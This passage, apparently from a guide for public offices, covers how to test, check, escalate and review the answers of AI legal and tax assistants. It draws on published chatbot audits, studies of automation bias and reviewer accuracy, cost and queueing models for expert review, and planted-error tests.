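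The government said in its defence that the chatbot gives information, not advice. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that it had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was much more accurate than people. Neidle objected that it gives the impression of providing advice. The Government Digital Service had found a related problem in earlier user research. According to its *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), some users believed the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. The Service responded by explaining the risk of hallucination when people first opened the chatbot.

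Other outsiders have since published mixed results. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which helps people who cannot afford tax advice:

- The chatbot answered a question about £5,000 of bank interest and tax returns correctly and in useful detail.
- It wrongly told someone giving a house to their sister that no capital gains tax would arise. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.
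- It told a person with a £33,000 pension that they did not have to repay their winter fuel payment. That is true only if their total taxable income, including any other sources, does not exceed £35,000.

The winter fuel answer later suggested checking the threshold, but a hurried reader might stop at the confident "No" in the first line. LITRG found overall accuracy below 90%, though it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax.

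Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* gives an example of an answer that is technically right but could mislead. The chatbot said that people do not start paying income tax at £12,570 a year, which is correct because tax begins with the next penny. It also repeatedly declined to tell the article's writer, Flanagan, how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. That may be the right response to a request for advice, but it leaves the person without help. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* reports that the chatbot draws on the tax authority's guidance on GOV.UK but not on its more detailed manuals.

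These examples don't disprove the 90% figure. Experts who choose questions near known thresholds will find errors in almost any assistant, and a few published examples cannot establish an error rate. But they show which kinds of question can produce errors that an overall average hides, and an office could add questions of each kind to its test set. A separate score for questions about income thresholds would have been more useful to parents earning £99,000 than the figure for all topics.

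### Compared with whom?

Murray's comparison with people is fair, because if experienced staff make many mistakes, an assistant can be an improvement without being perfect. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) provides rare figures on staff accuracy. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency and asked general questions whose answers they could check.

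| Topic | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The Canada Revenue Agency objected to broad readings of the 17% figure. In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), it points out that the figure rests on 50 calls and that general enquiries make up only about a fifth of its calls. These enquiries are also harder, because the answer often depends on the caller's circumstances. In recordings of real calls about people's own accounts, the auditors found 93% accuracy for individual taxes and 98% for benefits, though many of those calls were about getting into an online account. The score depends largely on the mix of questions, as it does with AI assistants.

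The agency measured its own accuracy at 92%. But when auditors re-examined a sample of its quality reviews, they found that the agency's evaluators had overlooked omissions. The evaluators had rated every business tax call in the sample accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 90% of those calls accurate and only 50% complete. An office that marks its assistant's answers without a list of required points could easily overlook omissions too.

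The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. Publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few for a firm comparison, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70% for Charlie and 44% to 97% for the other tools. Escoto, reporting on the audit for the Canadian news site CJME, describes Charlie as rule-based, which is an older kind of chatbot, so its score doesn't show how accurate the agency's newer generative chatbot is.

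The Canadian figures make it plausible that an assistant could do better than call-centre staff on general tax questions. They do not confirm Murray's claim, because the country, the questions and the marking were all different. Bearing & Course Advisory's *AI is exposing the organisation* raises a further difficulty. A single answer is only part of the service, because staff can also ask for more information, look at the caller's circumstances or pass the case to a specialist.

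An office can get a fairer baseline by giving its own test questions to a few experienced officers, with their usual materials and time. The markers should not know which answers came from people. If the officers also do badly on a question, the reference answer may be wrong or the guidance may need rewriting.

### Checking one answer

Even an assistant that passes the test will sometimes be wrong about the case on an officer's desk. She can check an answer in five steps, illustrated here with the reply about tax-free childcare:

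1. Open the cited source. She reads the official page or provision itself, not the assistant's quotation or summary. If the official page on eligibility gives an income limit, the claim that there is none fails at once.
2. Confirm that it is in force and applies. She checks the date of the version against the date of the events, and whether the text covers this scheme, this part of the country and this kind of person. A page about a different childcare scheme may have different limits.
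3. Look for exceptions. She reads the whole section, its definitions and its cross-references, and searches the official collection for anything the assistant did not cite. This is how she would learn that the limit refers to adjusted net income, which can differ from salary because it includes other income and allows some deductions, such as certain pension contributions.
4. Compare the facts. She lists what the rule requires and marks where the file proves each item. A salary of £100,000 does not settle the parent's adjusted net income, and the other parent's income matters too. Both are missing facts.
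5. Record the result. She notes the source and its version, whether she accepted, corrected or rejected the answer, and what is still missing.

The third step takes the most skill. An officer who knows the subject will often have an idea of where the exceptions are. A new colleague needs a checklist for each common type of case. The office can adapt these checklists from the required points in its test set.

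Opening the official source is a better check than asking a second AI tool or finding the same statement on several websites. Rees reports in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* that AI summaries and search engines gave businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax in 2026. The tax authority traced the mistake to a single website that others had copied, so comparing those sites would not have revealed it.

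### How much checking is enough?

A full check of every answer could take longer than doing the research without an assistant. The depth should therefore depend on what happens if the answer is wrong, and on how easily the office could put it right:

| How the officer will use the answer | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| As background, with no case depending on it | Open the cited source and confirm that it is current |
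| In a routine letter or decision that the office can easily correct | All five steps for the point that decides the outcome |
| For a refusal, a penalty, a repayment demand or advice about a deadline | All five steps for every legal requirement, and a second official who reads the sources before seeing the first official's conclusion |

These levels are a starting point, and an office should adjust them after timing the checks in a trial. An officer should move up a level if the answer combines several provisions or interprets a vague standard, because models have done worst on such questions. She should not move down a level just because the answer sounds confident.

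Answers in a person's favour need checking as well. An officer may be less suspicious of "eligible" than of "not eligible", but if the office pays a benefit by mistake and later demands it back, the person may already have spent the money.

Before launching a chatbot that answers the public directly, the office has to apply the same scale to its topics, with more test questions and a stricter limit on harmful errors where a mistake could make someone lose a benefit or an appeal. If the chatbot fails on such a topic, the office can restrict it to linking to the official page or giving a partial answer that states what is missing. The Government Digital Service already uses partial answers where GOV.UK does not contain a complete one. As the childcare answer shows, this approach is limited by the chatbot's ability to detect that its answer is incomplete.

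## Which answers should be escalated, and who settles them?

An officer can follow all five checking steps and still not know whether an answer is right. The official collection may contain nothing on the point, or a colleague may read the same sentence differently. She then needs a written rule for when to pass the question on, and to whom. Research on oversight gives offices little help in writing one. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications and found that the literature calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they see or whether they can overrule the system.

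### Seven triggers

An office can write down the following triggers for escalation. Software can help detect all of them, but each also requires some human judgment.

| Trigger | What software can detect | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No authoritative source | The search found nothing relevant, or no passage supports a sentence in the answer | Whether a provision exists outside the collection |
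| Sources that disagree | Two passages give different figures or dates | Whether both can be right, for example because they cover different groups |
| A missing decisive fact | An empty item on the checklist for that type of claim | Whether the fact could change this outcome |
| Discretion or a vague standard | Listed words such as "reasonable" or "good cause" | Whether settled practice already answers the point |
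| Different answers on repetition | The conclusion changes when the software repeats the question | Which answer is right, if any |
| Reviewers who disagree | Two officials have entered different conclusions | Whether they disagree about the facts or the law |
| Serious or irreversible consequences | The type of decision, such as a refusal or penalty, or a deadline within days | The person's circumstances, such as an eviction next week |

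This list is a proposal based on the errors described so far. No published trial appears to show how many wrong answers this list would catch or how many sound ones it would delay.

Software can detect a doubtful answer in two main ways. It can ask the same question several times and compare the replies. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, ten replies to a medical question fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. This disagreement is a warning sign, and finding it requires no reference text. Software can also check each claim in the answer against the sources. If the sources support three of four claims, the answer scores 0.75, and a system with a minimum score of 0.85 flags it.

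Asking the model the same question repeatedly does not reveal an error it makes every time, and comparing its answer with sources works only if the collection contains the right rule. The score required to skip human review determines how many doubtful answers reach people unchecked. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore treat setting this score as an accountability decision and want organisations to record their reasons.

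It helps if the software also records why it flagged an answer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on moderating online content, uses separate indicators for missing evidence and for gaps in the policy. With similar labels, an office could ask the claimant for a missing fact and refer a gap in the law to a lawyer.

Without that distinction, specialists can end up with questions that officers should have answered themselves. Dutch tax inspectors can put legal questions to "knowledge groups", panels of specialists within the tax administration. A paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, describes a plan to tighten the procedure because inspectors were too quick to conclude they had a legal question. Most taxpayers who asked for certainty needed their facts interpreted under existing law. The missing objection in the pay-cut case is likewise a matter for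 the officer rather than a lawyer.

The Dutch official gazette, Staatscourant (2017), describes a legal question as one whose answer may affect other cases and therefore amounts to new policy. An officer could use this as a test by asking whether the answer would change how the office decides someone else's claim.

### Who settles each kind of conflict?

When two runs of the assistant give different answers, the officer should check the provision herself and escalate the question if the provision doesn't settle it. She should not run the question ten more times and take the most common answer, because that answer can still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 model answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question in at least 80% of its runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Higher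 agreement was associated with more correct answers, but only weakly. The questions were unusually hard and the model is now old, so the 48% figure is not an error rate for benefits law.

**Conflicts between the assistant and official guidance.** The officer follows the guidance and reports the conflict to whoever maintains the assistant's sources, since the assistant may have searched an old edition. The Australian Taxation Office has a similar rule for technical questions in general. Its *Research a technical issue using our advice and guidance products* requires staff to look for and apply documents that set out the office's "precedential view". If the assistant cites a statute newer than the guidance, however, the officer should treat the problem as a conflict between guidance and statute.

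**When guidance conflicts with a statute**, the statute prevails. The ATO's *Law administration practice statements* notes that its directions to staff "are not law". But an officer who decides alone that the guidance is wrong will treat her claimants differently from her colleagues' claimants. The legal department should therefore decide what the statute means, and the officer should wait for its answer before deciding the claim. The ATO has a comparable rule for procedure. Under a practice statement from the ATO (2023), an officer who handles objections needs a senior executive's approval for any departure from the set approach that the statement does not already allow.

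Wrong guidance can be expensive for the people who followed it. DBA Lawyers, an Australian firm, explains that if non-binding material from the Australian Taxation Office is wrong, a taxpayer who followed it still owes the tax, although the office may waive penalties.

If two officials disagree about the facts, such as whether quitting within a week shows that the worker rejected the new pay, the official with authority over the claim decides. If they disagree about what the law means, a specialist should decide, because the more senior official may not know the subject better. In the Netherlands, Nextens reports, the inspector must apply the knowledge group's position to the case at hand. A specialist's ruling can bind an officer on what a rule means, but she still has to establish the facts, and a court may later reject the ruling.

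### When two rules of law point in opposite directions

Lawyers prefer higher law to lower, special law to general, and later law to earlier. The third rule can apply even if the legislature never repealed the older provision.

The rules for resolving conflicts between laws can themselves conflict. Suppose a 2016 act gives seasonal workers 28 days to appeal against a refusal of benefit, and a 2024 act gives all claimants 14 days without mentioning the earlier act. A seasonal worker appeals on day 20. Both acts have the same rank, so rank does not decide which prevails. The appeal is late under the rule that the later act prevails, but on time under the rule that the more specific act prevails.

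Linna and Linna write that a later law prevails over an earlier one only if the two have the same scope. Here the scopes differ, because the 2024 act covers everyone and the 2016 act covers only seasonal workers. On that view, the 28-day limit still applies and the worker is in time.

A lawyer would still have to check whether the legislature meant the 2024 act to replace all special time limits. She would look for a repeal clause, transitional provisions and the parliamentary papers. Linna and Linna warn that if parliament amended the bill, the committee's report replaces the reasons that accompanied the original text. An assistant that finds only the original reasons may therefore describe a purpose that parliament abandoned.

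The result would change if the 28-day limit were in a ministerial regulation, which ranks below an act. The act's 14-day limit would then normally prevail, however specific the regulation was, unless an act had allowed the minister to set a different limit.

The lawyer should first check that the two provisions really conflict. They may apply to different periods, or a person may be able to comply with both. Until she rules, the office can tell seasonal workers to appeal within 14 days, which is safe on either reading, but it should not reject an appeal that arrives on day 20.

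### Does it help to ask a second model?

An officer who doubts an answer may paste the question into another AI tool. There seem to be no figures on how often officials do this, but there is some evidence about the public. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for a real legal problem. Fifteen (9.8%) described comparing several models, and one person made the models "argue with each other". Others may have compared models without mentioning it.

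A second model is valuable if its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The value of their agreement then depends on how often they make the same mistakes:

| Relation between their errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 98.8% |
| The second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors | 92% | 93.5% |
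| Always the same errors | 100% | 90% |

Agreement raises the officer's confidence only from 90% to 93.5% in the second row, and not at all in the last row.

Tests suggest that models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one.

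The vote included some weak models, one of which scored only 57.7%, so a vote among the best few might have done better. Multiple-choice questions can also exaggerate the overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that agreement depends on the range of possible answers and on how attractive a particular wrong option is.

Some of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a document that none of the models had been given. Two assistants in a public office would have the same gap if both searched the same outdated collection.

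Using a model from another supplier may reduce shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. Models from the same developer shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models also shared more wrong answers than chance would explain.

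An office can therefore escalate an answer when models disagree, but agreement between them should not prevent escalation when there is another reason for it. Escalating on disagreement also increased unnecessary referrals in Demir's test.

### When is a referral worth its cost?

An office can compare the expected loss with and without expert review. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the review corrects the error, L the loss that a correction avoids, and C the cost of the review.

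- Expected loss without review: p × L
- Expected cost with review: C + p × (1 − d) × L

The review is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > C

For example, suppose an expert costs $80 an hour and spends 30 minutes on each referral, so C is $40. Suppose also that she catches 60% of errors. Dividing C by d × L then gives the lowest chance of error at which a referral pays:

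| Use of the answer | Loss if wrong | Refer if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a benefit claim | $3,000 | 2.2% |
| Requesting a document, with a second letter needed if the request is wrong | $200 | 33% |
| Background reading for staff | $50 | Never worth $40 |

If tests show that 5% of the assistant's answers on refusals are wrong, each $40 review avoids an expected loss of $90. If the expert catches only 20% of errors, the benefit falls to $30, which is less than the review costs. The loss to claimants would be just as large, so the office should then improve the review rather than abandon it.

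The estimate of p should come from the office's tests on that type of question. L is harder to estimate because losing $200 can make one person miss a rent payment but only annoy another, and no sum represents deportation to a dangerous country well. An office should refer serious or irreversible decisions without using the formula. The formula also assumes that experts never turn a right answer into a wrong one. If they sometimes do, the expected harm from those errors belongs in C.

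A review threshold taken from another field can be badly wrong for legal work. The content moderation study set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error. If reviewers always catch the error, review is worthwhile only when an answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. In the refusal example, the ratio is about 0.013, so the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.3%.

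Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use similar factors to decide which answers to review first. They calculate each answer's "review value" by multiplying the estimated chance of error by how easily someone could correct it and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial documents and scientific claims, half of which had been made wrong on purpose, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by review value selected about 102 wrong answers that could be corrected using the available evidence, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone.

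Despite the improvement, the new ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, including all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim. The equivalent error in a legal office is applying a rule to people it does not cover, which is one of the errors an expert most needs to see. Park and colleagues also gave no credit for stopping an answer that nobody could repair, although stopping it would protect a claimant. They used constructed errors and fixed repair rules, and did not test the method in an office. The method could help to order a queue, but it should not override the mandatory triggers.

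### Can the experts keep up?

An office that receives 500 queries a day and escalates 8% of them has 40 referrals. At 30 minutes each, they require 20 hours of expert work a day:

500 × 0.08 × 0.5 hours = 20 hours

If each expert can spend six hours a day on referrals, the office needs four experts. Three would supply 18 hours a day, so the backlog would grow by two hours, or four cases, every day. After 20 working days, 80 cases would be waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates tomorrow's backlog in the same way, as today's backlog plus new work minus capacity, with a minimum of zero.

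Even with four experts, a small rise in referrals would make waits much longer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models expert review as a queue that stays stable only if cases arrive more slowly than the experts together can finish them. In that standard model, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, 40 referrals a day would wait about half an hour on average. If the share of answers escalated rose from 8% to 9.2%, there would be 46 referrals a day and the average wait would be about 2.7 working hours.

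Researchers have proposed several ways to match review to capacity:

- The queueing study above adjusts the tolerated error rate so that the share of referred cases stays below a maximum.
- *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) changes the threshold for referral with the length of the queue. As expert review became more expensive in its experiments, the system referred fewer questions, and the answers it accepted without review became less accurate.
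- *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the extra waiting that a review causes for other tasks as part of its cost, and recommends checking a draft only if the risk is high enough to justify it.
- *Flow-by-Flow* caps the work that enters the normal queue. Submissions beyond the limits take a separate route that imposes a cost on each one.

These proposals rest on mathematical models and computer experiments, which cannot show how claimants would fare. If the escalation threshold depends on the length of the queue, a person refused benefit on a busy day could have less protection than someone refused on a quiet day. It would also be hard to justify charging someone for extra submissions if they are applying for subsistence benefits.

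The argument for a cap is stronger. Without one, overloaded experts may meet their targets by reading less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a cap replaces this hidden overload with an open choice about who gets reviewed, which others can audit and contest.

An office could keep its mandatory triggers fixed and adjust the escalation threshold only for low-stakes answers. If the mandatory cases alone are more than its experts can review, it should hire more experts or withdraw the assistant from some topics.

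### From the referral to the correction

Dutch and Australian tax offices have procedures that can serve as models for parts of the full route, but neither office designed them for AI legal assistants. No office appears to have tested the combined route proposed below, which uses the seasonal worker's appeal as an example.

1. **A named owner.** Each subject needs an expert with authority to settle questions, and a deputy. Australia's Tax Ombudsman (2025) found that calls from tax professionals went to the same junior officers who answered the public. These officers had very little technical training, and the Ombudsman thought that nobody should expect them to answer complex questions. Escalating a question to whoever is free would create the same problem.
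2. **A short referral.** Dutch inspectors have to state the facts, the relevant rules and their own view of the law. The officer would add the assistant's answer and the passages it used. Having to write down her own view may show her that she is missing a fact and doesn't need a lawyer yet.
3. **A time limit.** The owner might have until the end of the day if a deadline or payment is at risk, and three working days otherwise. If the owner misses the limit, the question goes to a named superior.
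4. **A message to the citizen.** The office tells the worker that a specialist is checking whether his appeal is in time, when he will hear, and that he need not send it again. It does not pass on the assistant's provisional conclusion. A public chatbot should give the person a way to reach an official, because a bare statement that the answer is uncertain leaves them stuck.
5. **A written ruling.** The lawyer records her answer, the provisions and their dates, and the facts on which the answer depends. "28 days" is not enough, because the next officer needs to know that the ruling covers only seasonal workers.
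6. **Corrected sources.** The person responsible for the collection adds the ruling, marks any guidance it replaces, and puts the question in the test set. Until the assistant passes, it should refer this question to staff.
7. **Corrected earlier answers.** Staff search for other seasonal workers who received the 14-day answer or had an appeal rejected as late. They start with those who can still appeal, and ask the lawyer whether the office can reopen the other cases.

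The office also has to decide whether to publish its rulings. The Dutch government acknowledged, in reply to a question in the Tweede Kamer, that there was a delay between when a knowledge group's position was adopted internally and when it was published as policy. The tax administration opened a website for these positions on 30 March 2023. *Observaties bij de publicatie van kennisgroepstandpunten* (2024), a paper by the Dutch association of tax advisers (NOB), notes that publication raised new questions, some without a clear answer yet. The first question it discusses is when taxpayers can rely on a position. An AI legal assistant that cites such a ruling to the public should therefore also show whether the ruling binds the office, whom it covers and when it took effect.

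## Do reviewers catch the errors, and does training help?

An escalation rule works only if the officer notices that an answer is doubtful, because no specialist sees the wrong answers she accepts. Experiments show that people who receive advice from software miss many of its errors and also reject much of its correct advice. Training is harder to assess, because a course can make staff faster or more confident without helping them find more errors.

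### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Reviewers can accept a machine's output too readily, which is called automation bias, but they can also reject advice that is right. In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) explains that two figures show whether people rely on a tool appropriately: how often they accept its correct output and how often they catch its incorrect output. An office needs both figures because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

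Research on earlier algorithms gives mixed evidence of automation bias in the public sector. Two public administration scholars ran three experiments in the Netherlands before language models were in common use. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first group was no more inclined to follow the prediction than the second, so the experiment produced no evidence of automation bias.

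The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

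The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens, and it is uncertain how far it applies to officials.

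The possibility still matters for an office that uses an AI legal assistant. If the assistant wrongly concludes that two workers quit without good cause, an officer might check the answer about one worker and accept the answer about the other because it matches what she expects of people like him. Her overall catch rate would not reveal this, so the office should also compare catch rates between groups of claimants.

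The absence of automation bias in these experiments offers only limited reassurance about AI legal assistants, because participants saw a simple prediction alongside the evidence against it. An officer using a legal assistant receives a reasoned paragraph and usually has to search for anything that contradicts it.

### What 125 caseworkers did with right and wrong answers

An experiment in Los Angeles comes much closer to the work of a public office. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average. They help people apply for benefits but do not decide the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme, known federally as SNAP.

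The questions were deliberately difficult. The researchers based the topics on federal records of common errors in SNAP cases, used GPT-4 to draft questions, and had two experts independently confirm each answer. In one example, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client who receives certain benefits can deduct it, but a younger adult without a disability cannot, so a caseworker who overlooks the client's age will get the answer wrong.

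A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion next to each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and made some wrong on purpose, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
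| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

On average, then, even the poor chatbots helped. But wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy on individual questions, even the easy ones. On the questions the control group had answered best, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly by themselves, only about 25 would after seeing a wrong suggestion. Many caseworkers evidently knew enough to answer correctly but changed their minds.

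The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Their accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap grew above 90%. On hard questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and suggest that caseworkers may have distrusted the chatbot or been unable to judge its quality.

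The two mistakes probably have the same cause. A caseworker who doesn't know the rule has little basis for telling good suggestions from bad ones, so she will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. Telling her to be more sceptical would reduce the first mistake but increase the second, so she needs a way to find out which suggestions are right.

The researchers asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other outside tools, so the results show how well people judge an answer from memory. An officer who opens the regulation should do better, but the experiment cannot show by how much. The questions were also multiple choice, whereas an officer at work has no list of alternatives to suggest that the assistant might be wrong.

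Attention may also affect accuracy. Only 63% of participants passed a check for careful reading. The researchers kept the others in the main results because caseworkers also face competing demands. Those who failed the check were less accurate on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

The caseworkers' real chatbot, built by the company Nava, scored 85% on all the questions in the study and between 76% and 82% on the sets that caseworkers received, so the results for the near-perfect chatbots are a poor guide to what this tool would achieve. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the chatbot's evaluation, reports that the tool improved accuracy by an average of 40%. This appears to be a relative increase, since a rise from 49% to 70% is 21 percentage points, or a little over 40% of the starting level. The average also includes the artificial chatbots, and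 more than half of their users saw suggestions that were at least 96% accurate.

### Do reasons, citations and confidence scores help?

Seeing an assistant's arguments as well as its conclusion might help a reviewer find mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested this by having people judge answers from GPT-3.5, an older model, with or without its arguments. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who saw the arguments were more accurate than those who did not, perhaps because a weak argument gave them something to question. Overall, participants who did not see the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone.

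However, the benefit of arguments is uncertain. The comparison was exploratory, not one of the study's main planned tests. In 20 cases, the model had given a wrong answer when the researchers prepared the questions but supported the right one during the experiment. Some participants therefore received correct help on questions counted as model errors, which may explain part of the improvement.

Citations help reviewers catch some errors but not others. A reviewer can use a legal database to check for invented cases and misquoted sources, which Williams calls errors of commission. With an omission, the reviewer has nothing to look up, and Williams concludes that the only way to find one is to repeat the work the tool was supposed to do.

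That is probably too strong for routine claims. An officer with a checklist of everything the law requires can see, without repeating the research, that an answer never mentions the worker's objection to a pay cut. For an unusual question with no checklist, Williams is right, and a careful review may take as long as answering from scratch.

People who review human work also miss omissions, as the Canadian tax agency's evaluators did. Reviewers can miss even false statements. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained made-up quotations and misdescribed other rulings. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) credits the judge's professionalism for catching the errors. But the court had already issued the opinion, so any earlier review had missed them.

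Confidence scores are a weaker aid, because models can be confidently wrong. In the Indian contract law test by John and colleagues, Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10, although it gave many wrong verdicts. It often applied rules that an amendment had changed. A reviewer who used these scores to decide what to check would have skipped some of the answers that most needed it. A date next to each cited provision would have been more useful, because it would have prompted the reviewer to ask whether the law had changed.

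### Does human review legitimise flawed tools?

If reviewers cannot do what an oversight policy expects of them, the policy may do more harm than having none. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and drew this conclusion. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes.
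2. The evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. People often accept wrong advice and override right advice, and explanations and training have not reliably solved the problem.
3. Requiring human oversight therefore makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. It also moves the blame for errors from the agency that chose the tool to the front-line official who signed the decision.

Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports their proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the justification.

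The natural reply to Green is that his evidence concerns badly designed review, and that reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks. Green cites one case that supports this. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could judge independently because they could see other information about the family. The Polish examiners in the study by Karp and colleagues, who were experts with marking criteria and read closely, also found many legal and logical weaknesses in AI-written rulings.

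The Los Angeles results fit both positions. Wrong suggestions misled caseworkers even on easy questions, as Green would expect. But the caseworkers had no sources to consult, so they lacked the independent information that helped the call screeners. The results are strong evidence against review from memory, but they do not show how well an officer would do with the statute, a checklist and enough time.

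The second half of Green's argument does not depend on the answer to that question. An office that has never measured what share of errors its reviewers catch has no basis for telling the public that human review makes the assistant safe. Williams finds a similar pattern in New York, where legal institutions responded to the lack of evidence about AI tools with procedures such as training mandates, checklists and review duties. He notes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but not how likely anyone is to notice. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that Europe's guarantees of human oversight may remain largely formal without effective scrutiny.

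In light of Green, an office should measure how well its reviewers catch errors before relying on them. If they miss most harmful errors on a topic, the office should change the review or not use the assistant for that topic.

### What is still wrong after review

The share of answers that remain wrong after review is the residual error. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong and reviewers catch and correct 60% of those. The remaining 40% get through:

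0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04, or 4% of all answers

If 4% of answers are still wrong after review, an office that handles 500 queries a day gives 20 wrong answers a day. A manager who knows only that "a human checks every answer" might expect almost none.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct answer, which the Los Angeles experiment gives good reason to doubt. Let e be the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of correct answers that reviewers wrongly change. Then:

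Residual error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

| Assistant's answers that are wrong (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct answers spoiled (f) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 60% | 3% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 60% | 3% | 3.7% |

In the last row, review nearly doubles the number of wrong answers. The assistant makes so few errors that reviewers have little to correct, but they can still change many correct answers to wrong ones. This would not justify removing the official, who has a legal duty to reach her own decision. But an office can reduce the damage by requiring a reviewer to cite a source before she changes an answer. If she has doubts but no source, she should escalate the question.

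A single catch rate can also hide which errors get through. Suppose ten out of 100 answers are wrong. Six contain a false statement or citation, and reviewers catch 90% of these. The other four leave out an exception, and reviewers catch 15% of those. On average, reviewers catch 5.4 + 0.6 = 6 errors, the same 60% as before. But 3.4 of the four errors they miss are omissions, so more citation checking could catch at most the other 0.6.

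These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. An office has to measure its own.

### Planting known errors

The researchers in Los Angeles could measure how people responded to wrong answers because they had inserted the errors themselves. An office can test its reviewers the same way. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

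A planted-error test for legal answers could work like this:

1. Experts take questions from closed cases, remove personal details, and prepare answers with one known fault each. They copy the faults that the assistant made in testing, including omissions.
2. They also prepare answers that are entirely correct, to measure how often reviewers spoil good work.
3. The office puts both into the reviewers' normal queue, where they look like any other answer.
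4. An answer counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies the fault. Rejecting it because of its style does not count.
5. The software stops every planted answer before it can reach a citizen or a case file.
6. The reviewer learns soon afterwards what she found and what she missed.

The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Small tests give only a rough figure. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. An office that wants separate figures for omissions and false citations needs to plant enough errors of each type.

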